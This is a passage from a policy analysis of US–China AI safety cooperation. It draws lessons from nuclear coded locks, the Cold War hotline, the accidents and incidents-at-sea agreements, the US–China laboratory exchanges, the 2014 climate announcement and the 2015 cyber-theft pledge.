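American testers have worked much more closely with Britain. The two countries' AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, before its release. Bucknall and colleagues call this collaboration because the institutes did the work jointly, and they call the Seoul ministers' statement coordination because its signatories agreed on aims and then pursued them separately. An exchange of best practices between the United States and China would fall between collaboration and coordination.

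The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a trial exercise that extended joint testing to more countries. Its members used two existing testing tools, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from a foundation in Singapore (unrelated to the Chinese company of that name). With the same software, testers in different countries can give a model the same tasks under the same conditions, so a difference in their results is less likely to come from how they ran the tests.

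The network's founders left China out, and China had no obvious institute to send anyway. Its nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared at the Paris summit in February 2025, three months after the network launched. Triolo describes the association as a network of organisations, so foreign institutes would still have to work out which of its members could speak for the government.

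The British and American institutes shared both values and procedures, so their success alone can't show which mattered more. Singapore's part in the network is better evidence, because its government restricts political speech much more than Britain's does, yet the other members could use its software. A tool for running tests works the same way under both countries' laws. This suggests that countries can test models' abilities together without sharing political values, though they would need to agree on more before testing political content.

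Shared procedures were not enough for joint testing either. OpenAI let two governments examine o1 before its public release, and had to trust both to protect its secrets. Britain and the United States have exchanged intelligence for decades, and Singapore is a close security partner of both. China has no such relationship with the United States, so an American company would be very unlikely to give Chinese officials an unreleased model. The lack of trust over secrets is therefore a bigger obstacle to joint testing with China than differences in values.

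Some of the experts Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai proposed that the two countries use shared test suites and recognise each other's results. Sceptics fear that this would lend respectability to China's controls on political content. The two governments could avoid that by recognising results only for named abilities, such as finding flaws in software, and excluding all tests of political content from the agreement.

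## US–Soviet sharing of nuclear safety methods

At the height of the Cold War, American officials told the Soviet Union about one of their own nuclear safeguards, although they trusted Moscow with very few secrets. The two governments had opposed values and aimed missiles at each other, so this is a hard test of whether rivals can share safety practices. Siddiqui and colleagues cite the precedent as proof that dialogue can coexist with rivalry. RAND suggests that with AI, too, the United States may want to make its competitors safer for the sake of its own safety.

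### A lock for a nuclear weapon

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Without the code, neither a thief nor an officer trying to start a war alone can arm the weapon. The United States developed these locks around 1960, when it had many nuclear weapons in allied countries. Inspectors had found allied aircraft on runways with American nuclear bombs loaded, a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and a young sentry with a rifle as the only American control.

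In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memo from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which listed four possible purposes for a lock: stopping a single deranged person, satisfying the legal requirement of American control, preventing troops from using a weapon without permission during a crisis, and making a weapon useless to a foreign power that had seized it. Each was technically harder to achieve than the one before. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops, but couldn't yet defeat a government with time to take the weapon apart. The widest version of the programme would cost about $23 million.

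Some of the first locks were electromechanical switches that needed a preset number, and others were combination locks covering the socket for an arming plug. Engineers later buried the lock deep inside the weapon so that a thief couldn't wire around it, and designed it to disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

American commanders at first resisted locks on nuclear weapons, partly because they feared a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. They accepted the locks when they saw that they could deploy locked weapons more widely without losing control of them. A safety method can therefore make a government more willing to deploy a dangerous technology. The same could happen with AI if better tests lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

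### What Washington told Moscow

An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States stood to gain if the Soviet Union copied the idea of putting coded locks on nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's top lawyer, described the new American locks in a public speech. Officials were willing to let Moscow know that the locks existed and what they were for. They kept secret the codes, circuit designs and details of how a lock connected to the warhead, which could have helped an enemy defeat the lock or understand the weapon.

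In 1971, the United States went further and offered to help the Soviet Union with the technology. Soviet engineers developed a similar system, but it is unclear how much American information helped them. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons out of their generals' hands.

The two governments' different values mattered little here, because a code works the same way under either. Each government wanted sole control over the use of its weapons, and neither had to approve of how the other decided whether to use them.

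A government may take decades to use a good method after learning of it. Even in the United States, adopting locks for nuclear weapons took much longer than disclosing them. In 1974 the defence secretary discovered that many of the country's smaller nuclear weapons still had no lock, and in 1981 about half of its weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks.

### Ding on when sharing works

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and one of Siddiqui's co-authors, asks why the United States has given some rivals this kind of help and refused it to others. Ding compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia after 1991, China and Pakistan, and attributes the pattern partly to political will and partly to the technology. Leaders must fear a rival's accident more than they fear strengthening its arsenal before they will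 help, and the technology limits what even willing leaders can share.

To copy a simple safety device, a rival mainly needs the idea. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch could prevent a weapon from arming, they could design their own. More complex safeguards depend on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing a job and can't fully write down. For example, a manual can list the sensors in a plutonium store, but an experienced inspector also knows which alarms staff tend to ignore. People pass on this knowledge through long visits and joint work, during which they may also give away secrets. According to Ding, governments therefore allow such exchanges only where scientists on both sides already know and trust each other.

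Russia fits this explanation well, and Pakistan fits it too. American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, after the Soviet collapse left Russia's nuclear materials at risk, and their scientists dealt with each other as equals. In Pakistan, the United States spent about $100 million after 2001 on helicopters, detection equipment and training to protect nuclear sites, but it did not share the locks used on its own weapons. American officials saw legal obstacles, and Pakistani officials feared a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons.

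But these countries differed in much more than the ties between scientists. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and on fairly good terms with Washington, which would have made cooperation easier even without those ties. Ding's explanation is plausible, but with so few cases it is hard to separate from the politics of the time. China is the most useful of the four cases, because its scientists had known American ones for years before the two governments considered working together on nuclear security.

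### The US–China laboratory exchanges

The fullest account is Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped to start the exchanges, traces the contacts back to a Chinese delegation's visit to Los Alamos in 1978. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, toured China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen and brought home a Chinese request for help with PALs. The Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reason looks weak, since the treaty bans assistance to keep weapons from spreading to states without them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. The Clinton administration turned down a similar request in the 1990s because it thought the answer would reveal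 too much about American weapon design.

China needed better nuclear safety methods. After talking to China's weapons scientists, Hecker and colleagues concluded in 1994 that the scientists had built the arsenal mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling to keep it safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside goes off by accident.

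In July 1994 the State Department approved a programme between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories. Hecker wanted it to begin with basic science in order to build trust, and to include weapon safety, which particularly interested the Chinese hosts. The State Department limited it to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six government bodies supervised the American scientists. Joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how to combine technologies for guarding and accounting for nuclear material into one system.

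This was an exchange of working methods of a kind the American and Chinese governments have not yet arranged for AI, but it had clear limits. When Hecker and four colleagues visited the Chinese weapons academy in October 1994, their hosts carried out a nuclear test that week without telling them. The exchange also involved intelligence. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 worked in or with foreign intelligence analysis.

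The programme ended in 1999 after a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen designs for America's most advanced warheads. An official review team led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, but thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The team also advised keeping scientific contacts under study because they might improve safety. Congress ignored that advice, American agencies strongly discouraged contact, and China broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories.

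The joint projects can't have been the source of the leak, because the evidence of spying came from a Chinese informant who approached the CIA in 1995, two years before the projects started. This doesn't rule out the earlier visits, though Hecker says nobody has ever proved the accusations of espionage at Los Alamos. He has an interest in defending a programme he helped to create and a laboratory he ran.

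Hecker's account supports a stronger criticism than the one about stolen designs. In his view, Chinese scientists wanted to learn "how" Americans did research more than "what" they knew about particular weapons. They studied how American laboratories recruited people, ran experiments and checked computer models, and China's weapons academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Much of that learning came from universities and from scientists who returned home, not from the official programme. But it was tacit knowledge, which Ding considers necessary for sharing complex safeguards, and it helped China build a stronger weapons programme.

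Efforts to restart the exchanges failed over one sentence in a proposed letter. China's General Qian Shaojun wanted the Energy Department to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the department's nuclear security agency, could get Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Qian would not give way, partly because the Cox Report had also humiliated Chinese weapons scientists. Their own families and friends appeared to believe that they had relied on stolen American work.

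Civilian cooperation recovered because it did not depend on the weapons laboratories. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material, and they later opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Rivalry has since "derailed official engagement" in civilian cooperation too, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that co-hosted unofficial talks at the centre in July 2026 (NTI 2026). China's weapons academy kept working with Russian weapons institutes until at least 2020, so China still had partners when the United States refused to cooperate, while the United States lost its view of the Chinese programme.

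This history suggests that trust between scientists is not enough. American and Chinese scientists had built good relations over two decades, but they could not protect the programme from a political scandal in either country.

### The hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement

Rivals also need to warn each other when something goes wrong. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States put its strategic forces one step below readiness for general war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. Neither leader wanted a war, but an accident or a misjudgement could have started one. Important messages between them took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line.

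| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any emergency, as the leaders judged it | A dangerous approach or manoeuvre, or a planned exercise that could endanger ships or aircraft |
| Operators | Military staff in Washington and their counterparts in Moscow, on behalf of the two leaders | Ships' captains, then naval attachés, with a yearly meeting of the two navies |
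| Record of use | First used in a crisis in June 1967, and again in the Middle East war of 1973 | Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not stop |

The hotline was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to be accurate. The Pentagon still ran the American end in the 1970s, according to the Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977). Operators exchanged test messages every hour to confirm that the line worked and that someone was at the other end.

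During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the planes were in the air, before Soviet commanders could mistake them for an American intervention. He did not have to reveal any military secrets, and he had to trust the Soviets only to read the message.

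The two governments did not define "emergency" in 1963, but their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents was more specific. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and created a risk of nuclear war. Each would also give notice if its early-warning systems detected unidentified objects, and announce in advance any missile launch beyond its own territory towards the other, according to PNND, an international network of legislators working on nuclear disarmament.

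The same agreement was much looser on safety methods. Each side would maintain whatever safeguards it "considers necessary". During the negotiations, Washington told its delegation to reword a draft statement so that it would not imply any joint system against accidental launches. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration similarly leaves each country to its own methods, but the Cold War governments also agreed on a list of events that obliged them to call each other.

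### The Incidents at Sea agreement

American and Soviet warships had followed and harassed each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The navies wanted to end this because their sailors were at risk. In May 1972 they agreed that ships would keep a safe distance, use a common set of signals and stop practising attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at each other. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail.

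If something still went wrong, the navies could deal with it through their attachés and raise it at the yearly meeting, without involving political leaders. That routine helped the agreement survive the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the collapse of détente. But the agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to protest their passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed.

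Several American allies, including Britain, West Germany and France, signed similar agreements with Moscow in the late 1980s. Each could adopt the same rules without joining the American agreement, because a rule about passing distance works between any two navies.

### A treaty that began with three states

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took a different approach with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They negotiated it in Moscow in July, signed it on 5 August and opened it to all other states three days later. More than 100 had signed by the end of the year.

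The three governments had wanted a complete ban, but they couldn't agree on how to detect underground explosions. The Soviet Union would accept no more than two or three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted more. They reached a treaty by leaving out underground tests. Each could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from outside the others' borders, so none had to let inspectors in.

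Opening the partial test ban treaty to other countries made sense because radioactive fallout crossed borders and each new member removed a possible source. But France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere. The founders had also chosen terms that let them keep testing underground, which they did for more than a quarter of a century, and the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of inspections once it had the partial ban. Wide membership did not make the treaty more demanding, and its early success may have reduced the pressure to ban underground tests.

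Adding a hundred countries to the US–Soviet hotline would not have improved it and might have ruined it, because an urgent warning depends on two people who know whom to call. A promise not to do something, however, is more useful when more countries make it. Other nuclear powers could adopt the Lima statement's promise of human control over nuclear weapons without joining any US–China exchange of AI test methods.

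### How far the analogy holds for AI

Governments owned every nuclear weapon and could count them. Kennedy could order locks for American weapons, and state laboratories would build them. But companies build frontier AI models, so an American or Chinese official who learns of a better safety test still has to get a company to use it. China's regulators can compel companies more easily than CAISI can.

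A bigger difference is that AI models can be copied. A permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, stays in place if the weapon is stolen. A company that runs a model on its own servers has similar control because it can refuse requests or cut off users, but it loses that control once it publishes the model's weights. No known lock would protect an open-weight model the way a PAL protects a warhead, so the two governments would have to concentrate on what happens before release.

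AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons technology. The United States replaced its last mechanical locks in 1987, 25 years after Kennedy's order, and the basic idea was still sound. Advice on testing an AI model can be out of date within a year. A single disclosure like McNaughton's speech would therefore achieve less for AI, which makes regular meetings more important.

Finally, a lock such as a PAL does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas some methods for testing an AI model also help to improve it. RAND therefore treats the PAL case as a warning as well as an encouragement, and would prefer the two governments to discuss protocols rather than technical matters. But officials can put protocols in a document, and documents leave out the tacit knowledge that regulators most need.

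Even so, some ideas may be worth sharing on their own. If American testers explained why questions about biological weapons need a separate threshold, without revealing the questions, they would be doing roughly what McNaughton did. Chinese regulators, whose required tests don't cover the subject, could then design their own tests for it. They could do this without agreeing with Americans about free speech, just as the Politburo could want a lock on nuclear weapons without agreeing with Americans about democracy.

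The 1971 agreement is a good model for the AI incident channel, whose triggers the two governments have not yet published. The agreement's most useful word is "unexplained", because the same wording would let a government report that an AI agent was behaving strangely in another country's networks before it knew the cause, and without admitting fault. Hourly test messages are just as easy to copy. But a warning about AI may have to start with a company, whereas early-warning radars belonged to governments.

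The laboratory exchanges are the closest precedent for comparing AI tests, and they failed for political reasons that could easily recur. American and Chinese AI companies already often accuse each other of theft, and a scandal over one accusation could end an unrelated exchange. The two governments could prepare for that by limiting the exchange to civilian testers and by recording at the outset what each side may disclose and what it expects to gain. Six years after the laboratory exchanges ended, Brooks could not get Washington to put its expected gains in writing, which would have been much easier to agree on in 1994.

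## US–China agreements on climate and cyber theft that others took up

A few governments can agree on something and then offer it to everyone else, as the three founders of the Partial Test Ban Treaty did in 1963. The United States and China did this twice in the 2010s. In November 2014 they announced climate targets together, and a phrase they had negotiated went into the Paris Agreement a year later. It is still part of that treaty, to which nearly every country belongs. In September 2015 they promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and the G20 adopted almost the same promise within two months. By the American account, China kept its promise for about two years before plainly breaking it.

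### Two national targets

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' climate targets in Beijing on 12 November 2014. Under the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030, or earlier if possible, and to get about 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030.

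The American target specified the size of the cut and the baseline year. China said when its emissions would peak but not at what level, so they could rise much further before then without breaking its pledge. Neither target was legally binding, but anyone with good energy statistics could check both. By 2024 China was close to its 20 percent target, while American emissions were only about a fifth below their 2005 level a year before the deadline.

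A global climate agreement without China and the United States would have left out a large share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014) put China's share at 29 percent and America's at 16 percent, while the White House said the two together produced over a third.

The announcement also covered some exchange of methods. A joint working group already had projects on vehicles, industrial boilers and emissions data management, and leading cities from both countries would meet to share best practices. The two governments had also agreed to a joint peer review of their wasteful fossil fuel subsidies under the G20, in which each government describes its own subsidies and officials from elsewhere question the description. The United States and China published their reviews in 2016, and Germany and Mexico followed in 2017. These reviews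 are closer to an exchange of governance methods than the emissions targets are, because officials had to explain how they decided that a subsidy was wasteful, and other countries then used the same procedure.

### Six words on national circumstances

Countries had argued for two decades about who should cut emissions. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, they have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. China and India are not in the annex that lists the developed countries. Carbon Brief's *Briefing* explains that India and others defended the principle because it left most of the work to rich countries. The United States replied that several emerging economies would count as developed by 2020 and should start cutting too.

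Obama and Xi kept the old principle and added "in light of different national circumstances". China could tell its partners that the principle was still in place. The United States got a standard that, unlike a fixed list, could change as a country grew richer.

The phrase was useful within a month, when negotiators met in Lima to prepare for Paris. Large developing countries wanted the text to separate the listed countries from the rest, and developed countries flatly refused, according to *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Lima* (2017) by C2ES, an American climate think tank. The compromise restated the principle with the six extra words. Beijing Review's *Looking Back at Xi's Displomacy* (2014) reports that an early draft had left out the principle, and that negotiators settled the matter by quoting the US–China announcement.

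Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, was praising Xi's diplomacy, but others noticed the same thing. Third World Network's *Lima Update No. 26* (2014), written from the side of developing countries, notes that the final language matches the announcement. It adds that China's negotiating group had made the principle its top concern. China, one of the group's most powerful members, had therefore accepted the compromise before the conference opened.

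G20 leaders (2015) repeated the phrase at their summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2015. The Paris Agreement, adopted that December and reproduced in the UK Government's *Paris Agreement*, uses the phrase in its preamble and in Article 2, with one "the" added. IGES, a Japanese environmental research institute, considers the phrase the decisive difference from the 1992 wording.

### How much credit the announcement deserves

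In the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), the Obama administration called the two countries' leadership "a major contributor" to what governments achieved in Paris. The wording supports this claim, since the shared phrase can be traced from one text to the next. Obama and Xi also reaffirmed their commitment to a deal in *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015), about nine weeks before the Paris conference opened.

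But UN members had started the process before the US and China made their joint announcement in Beijing. Northeastern University School of Law's *Some Headway Made at Lima Climate Change Conference* (2014) traces the negotiations to a 2011 decision known as the Durban Platform. In 2013 UN members invited every country to submit its own climate plan, if possible by the first quarter of 2015, and Obama and Xi repeated that date. In October 2014, a month before the Beijing announcement, the European Union pledged a 40 percent cut in emissions, as China Daily noted at the time.

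The Lima conference is also a reason not to give the announcement too much credit. According to C2ES's *COP 20 Lima* (2014), delegates arrived with a sense of momentum, partly from the announcement and partly from nearly $10 billion in pledges to a new climate fund, but the talks ran 30 hours past their deadline and made no real progress on the larger issues.

The G20 recorded that more than 160 parties had submitted plans by mid-November 2015. Some may have done so because the two largest emitters had gone first, which removed a popular excuse for waiting. Nobody can say how many, because the UN had also invited all of them to submit plans. The two governments probably removed an obstacle from a process that others had built, and they did not have to create a forum or persuade anyone to attend it.

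Something similar happened with hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. Small island states had proposed a global phase-down in 2009. In 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, Obama and Xi agreed to support one, and in 2016 nearly 200 countries adopted a binding timetable for it in Kigali.

The Paris Agreement could include almost every country because each sets its own target, which is Gilligan's way around the trade-off between broad and deep agreements. The targets that the United States and China announced in 2014 were an early example. If they had insisted on the same percentage cut, they would probably have had nothing to announce.

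### The suspension of 2022 and the Sunnylands statement

In August 2022 China suspended its climate talks with the United States, along with several military channels, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The dispute was unrelated to emissions. A working group that the two governments had announced in Glasgow the year before had not yet started work. Both countries still attended the UN climate conference in Egypt that November and kept their obligations under the Paris Agreement, since neither needed the other's consent.

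Climate envoys John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua met in California in early November 2023 and published the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) a week later. David Waskow, quoted in the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2023), said the Sunnylands statement confirmed that the US and China had restarted their joint efforts after a "months-long hiatus". The two countries finally put the Glasgow working group into operation, according to *China, US to put climate working group into operation* (Hou, 2023).

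The timing of the statement was probably deliberate. Li notes in *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement* that it appeared a day before Biden and Xi met and less than three weeks before COP28, the UN climate conference in Dubai. The envoys used it to set out what the conference's main decision should contain. IISD's *US and China Agree to Enhance Cooperation on Climate Change* (2023) lists their points, which include progress already made, the need for much more ambition, and help for countries adapting to a warmer climate. The point about ambition included another reference to "different national circumstances".

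Kerry and Xie also agreed that two small teams would do detailed technical work on methane and that the wider conference would hear about it. Their governments would set up a group of specialists to work out methane actions and targets for their next national climate plans, according to IEA's *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2024). They would also host a summit on methane and similar gases in Dubai with the United Arab Emirates, according to the environmental institute IGSD (2023).

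In Dubai, countries set a goal that Kerry and Xie had supported, tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. The G20 had backed the same goal in September, so the envoys were again adding support to an existing idea. The conference also called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems, which went further than the envoys' language on replacing coal, oil and gas in power generation.

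### Two American withdrawals

US withdrawals from the Paris Agreement have damaged the climate arrangement more than the Taiwan dispute did. President Trump announced the first in June 2017. The agreement's rules delayed the exit until November 2020, and President Biden brought the country back in February 2021, so the absence lasted less than four months. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

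The treaty could not keep the United States in, but it did keep other countries in, since none followed the Americans out the first time. It also gave the United States something to rejoin, and gave China governments other than Washington to report to. At Sunnylands both governments had said that their 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases, not only carbon dioxide. Xi announced a target of that kind in September 2025, eight months after Trump's order. China may have had its own reasons, since it sells much of the world's clean energy equipment. But if the promise had existed only between the two governments, Xi could easily have dropped it once Washington did.

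### The promise on commercial theft

American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing companies' secrets. In the weeks before Xi's state visit in September 2015, newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. After this threat, the two presidents announced a cyber agreement on 25 September.

Both governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", according to the White House fact sheet. The promise covered theft of trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only when committed "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". It did not cover spying for military or political purposes.

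This distinction suited the United States better than China. Obama said at the time that the American government did not engage in cyber espionage for commercial gain, so by his account the promise required no change in American practice. In China, where the state owns many of the largest companies, officials may find it harder to separate national security from commercial advantage. The two governments agreed to the same wording without settling that difference.

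The two governments also agreed that ministers would meet twice a year, starting before the end of 2015, to review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. The fact sheet lists the agencies that would take part and provides for a hotline to deal with problems with a request. Officials met three times by the end of 2016. The Trump administration then moved the subject into a broader dialogue on law enforcement, which met once, in October 2017.

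At a press conference with Xi, Obama asked whether words would be "followed by action", according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). Neither government had agreed to let anyone inspect its hackers, so evidence of compliance would have to come from the victims of hacking.

### From two governments to the G20

In the same agreement, the United States and China welcomed a report that a UN group of governmental experts had finished in July 2015. Experts from 20 countries, including these two, had agreed on voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One was that a state should not deliberately damage another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The experts had not included a ban on commercial theft, so the two presidents' promise on that subject went beyond the report.

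The leaders of the G20 took up that promise seven weeks later, at Antalya on 16 November. They affirmed that "no country should conduct or support" such theft, and continued in nearly the same words as Obama and Xi. They also welcomed the UN experts' report and affirmed that international law applies to states' conduct online. The White House's *G-20 Summit in Antalya, Turkey* (2015) describes this as building on the September agreement. The United States helped the promise spread, and Obama told reporters that it had drafted the norms, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*.

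The G20's pledge on cyber theft was weaker than the US–China one. In September 2015 the US and Chinese governments each said what they "will" not do, while in November the G20 said what countries "should" not do. The G20 leaders also left out the regular review and the hotline. Britain, Australia and Canada each exchanged similar promises with China between October 2015 and June 2017, which gave them at least a direct commitment from China to cite.

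### FireEye's count

The best public evidence on whether China kept its word comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, studied 72 hacking groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, it identified 262 of their network compromises, which it defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 affected organisations in the United States and 80 affected organisations elsewhere.

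FireEye's monthly count of compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 percent in two years and reported that China appeared to be abiding by its pledge.

It is hard to credit the pledge for the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their agreement. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suspected that someone in China had arranged it to avoid embarrassment, but the decline was already under way. FireEye offered three other explanations for it.

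- Xi was bringing China's military hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends. Some of the theft may have been unauthorised business on the side.
- Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in detail. FireEye's own report of 2013, on a unit of the Chinese army, was the best known.
- The American government had begun to retaliate. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions.

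The charges against the officers match the start of the decline most closely, since they came a month after the April figure. The largest military reorganisation matches the timing least, because Xi ordered it at the end of 2015, when most of the decline was over. Earlier steps towards central control could still have contributed. The agreement may also have been partly a result of the decline. If China's leaders were already reducing commercial theft because it was doing them more harm, they could promise to stop and get a successful state visit in return.

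FireEye's count has weaknesses too. It covers only what the company saw through its own customers and investigations, so a hacker who moved to targets it couldn't see would drop out of the count. The monthly chart shows active compromises, so one that lasted from January to June would appear in six monthly totals. That is how a single month could have more than 70 when the whole period had 262. Victims also tend to discover a break-in months after it starts, so the latest figures could be too low. And FireEye had exposed Chinese hackers itself, which gave it some interest in finding that exposure works. These weaknesses probably don't account for the whole 90 percent fall, but they leave its real size uncertain.

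Hackers can also become harder to detect. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused, and 13 groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. One group that had first broken into an American software company in 2012 returned in early 2016 and looked at files on navigation projects.

Even this was not clearly a violation. FireEye did not see the group copy anything, and navigation technology has military as well as commercial uses. To prove a breach, an investigator would have to show that a government directed or knowingly supported the theft and intended a company to profit from it, and FireEye usually could not determine the purpose of a break-in.

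### Theft after the agreement

American officials later said that the theft had resumed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement" and that its behaviour had eroded over the past year, according to Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says*. Reuters' *China violating anti-hacking agreement* reports that Joyce also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement. By his account, the agreement was a partial and temporary success.

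The US Trade Representative gave a harsher assessment that month. According to FreightWaves' *USTR*, the office found that Chinese cyber theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March 2018. The office was defending tariffs on Chinese goods at the time, so it had a reason to present the worst picture. Joyce had less reason to do so, and prosecutors had also brought charges in specific cases, including one over the hacking of the satellite navigation company Trimble.

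The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China may never have meant to give up commercial espionage and only wanted to stop getting caught. Worsening relations between the two countries are another possible cause of the decline. But by Joyce's account, the decline began in late 2017, several months before the first large American tariffs on Chinese goods, so the trade war may have worsened it without starting it.

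Although the G20 promise did not prevent any of this, it gave other countries a standard to cite. In December 2018 Britain joined the United States and other allies in blaming hackers linked to Chinese intelligence for a worldwide campaign of commercial theft. The British government said the campaign went against China's 2015 promise to Britain and the G20 commitment. Without those commitments, Britain would have had to base its complaint on the agreement between the United States and China, to which it was not a party.

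### What outsiders could check

| | Climate announcement, 2014 | Cyber agreement, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A different target for each country | The same ban for both governments |
| What outsiders can measure | Emissions and energy use | Break-ins that someone detects, but rarely their purpose |
| Who can check | UN reviewers, energy agencies and independent researchers | Victims, security companies and intelligence agencies |
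| Wider text | A treaty with regular national reports | A G20 communiqué with no reports |
| When relations worsened | China stopped the talks in 2022, but both countries stayed in the treaty | Theft grew again from about late 2017, by the American account |

Wider adoption protected the climate commitment much better than the cyber one, and two differences probably explain most of the gap. Parties to the Paris Agreement have to submit new plans every five years and report on their progress, so others can see when a government does nothing. A government that breaks the cyber promise can deny it, as China did, and its accusers may have to reveal intelligence to prove their case.

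The climate promise was also easier to keep, since each country had chosen its own target, and China's roughly matched where its energy policy was already heading. The cyber agreement required Chinese agencies to give up theft that had been useful to them. Wider membership would not have removed that temptation, and comparing the two agreements cannot show how much it mattered relative to the lack of reporting.

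### AI methods compared with emissions and theft

Some AI governance methods, such as labelling rules, model registers and lists of required tests, resemble climate plans in that governments can publish them and outsiders can compare them across countries. The Bletchley signatories have already claimed the kind of flexibility the Paris Agreement allows, noting that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances". Unlike parties to the Paris Agreement, however, they do not have to write down what they intend to do in their circumstances.

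The United States and China could follow the example of their 2014 climate announcement by publishing, on the same day, short accounts of which dangers they ask companies to test for, whether the tests are compulsory, and what happens when a model fails. China would have to disclose that its required tests contain no questions on biological weapons, and the United States would have to disclose that companies can ignore CAISI's findings. Other governments could then publish their own accounts at the UN Dialogue or an AI summit.

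Such accounts would be harder to compare than emissions, because safety has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. A model that refuses 95 percent of the forbidden questions in one country's test may do badly on another's. But AI testing depends less on reciprocity. A country that cuts its emissions gets only a small share of the benefit, while a country that catches a dangerous model before release protects itself first, so it has a reason to test well even if the other side does not.

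What happens inside a laboratory before a model's release is, like cyber theft, hard for another government to check. A foreign official cannot see whether a company ran a test properly or whether a regulator ignored the result. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since foreign testers can download and examine them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. A promise about military AI is harder still to check. The agreement on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen would have the main weakness of the 2015 promise, because a breach would be secret and whether it counted as a breach would depend on what "involved" means.

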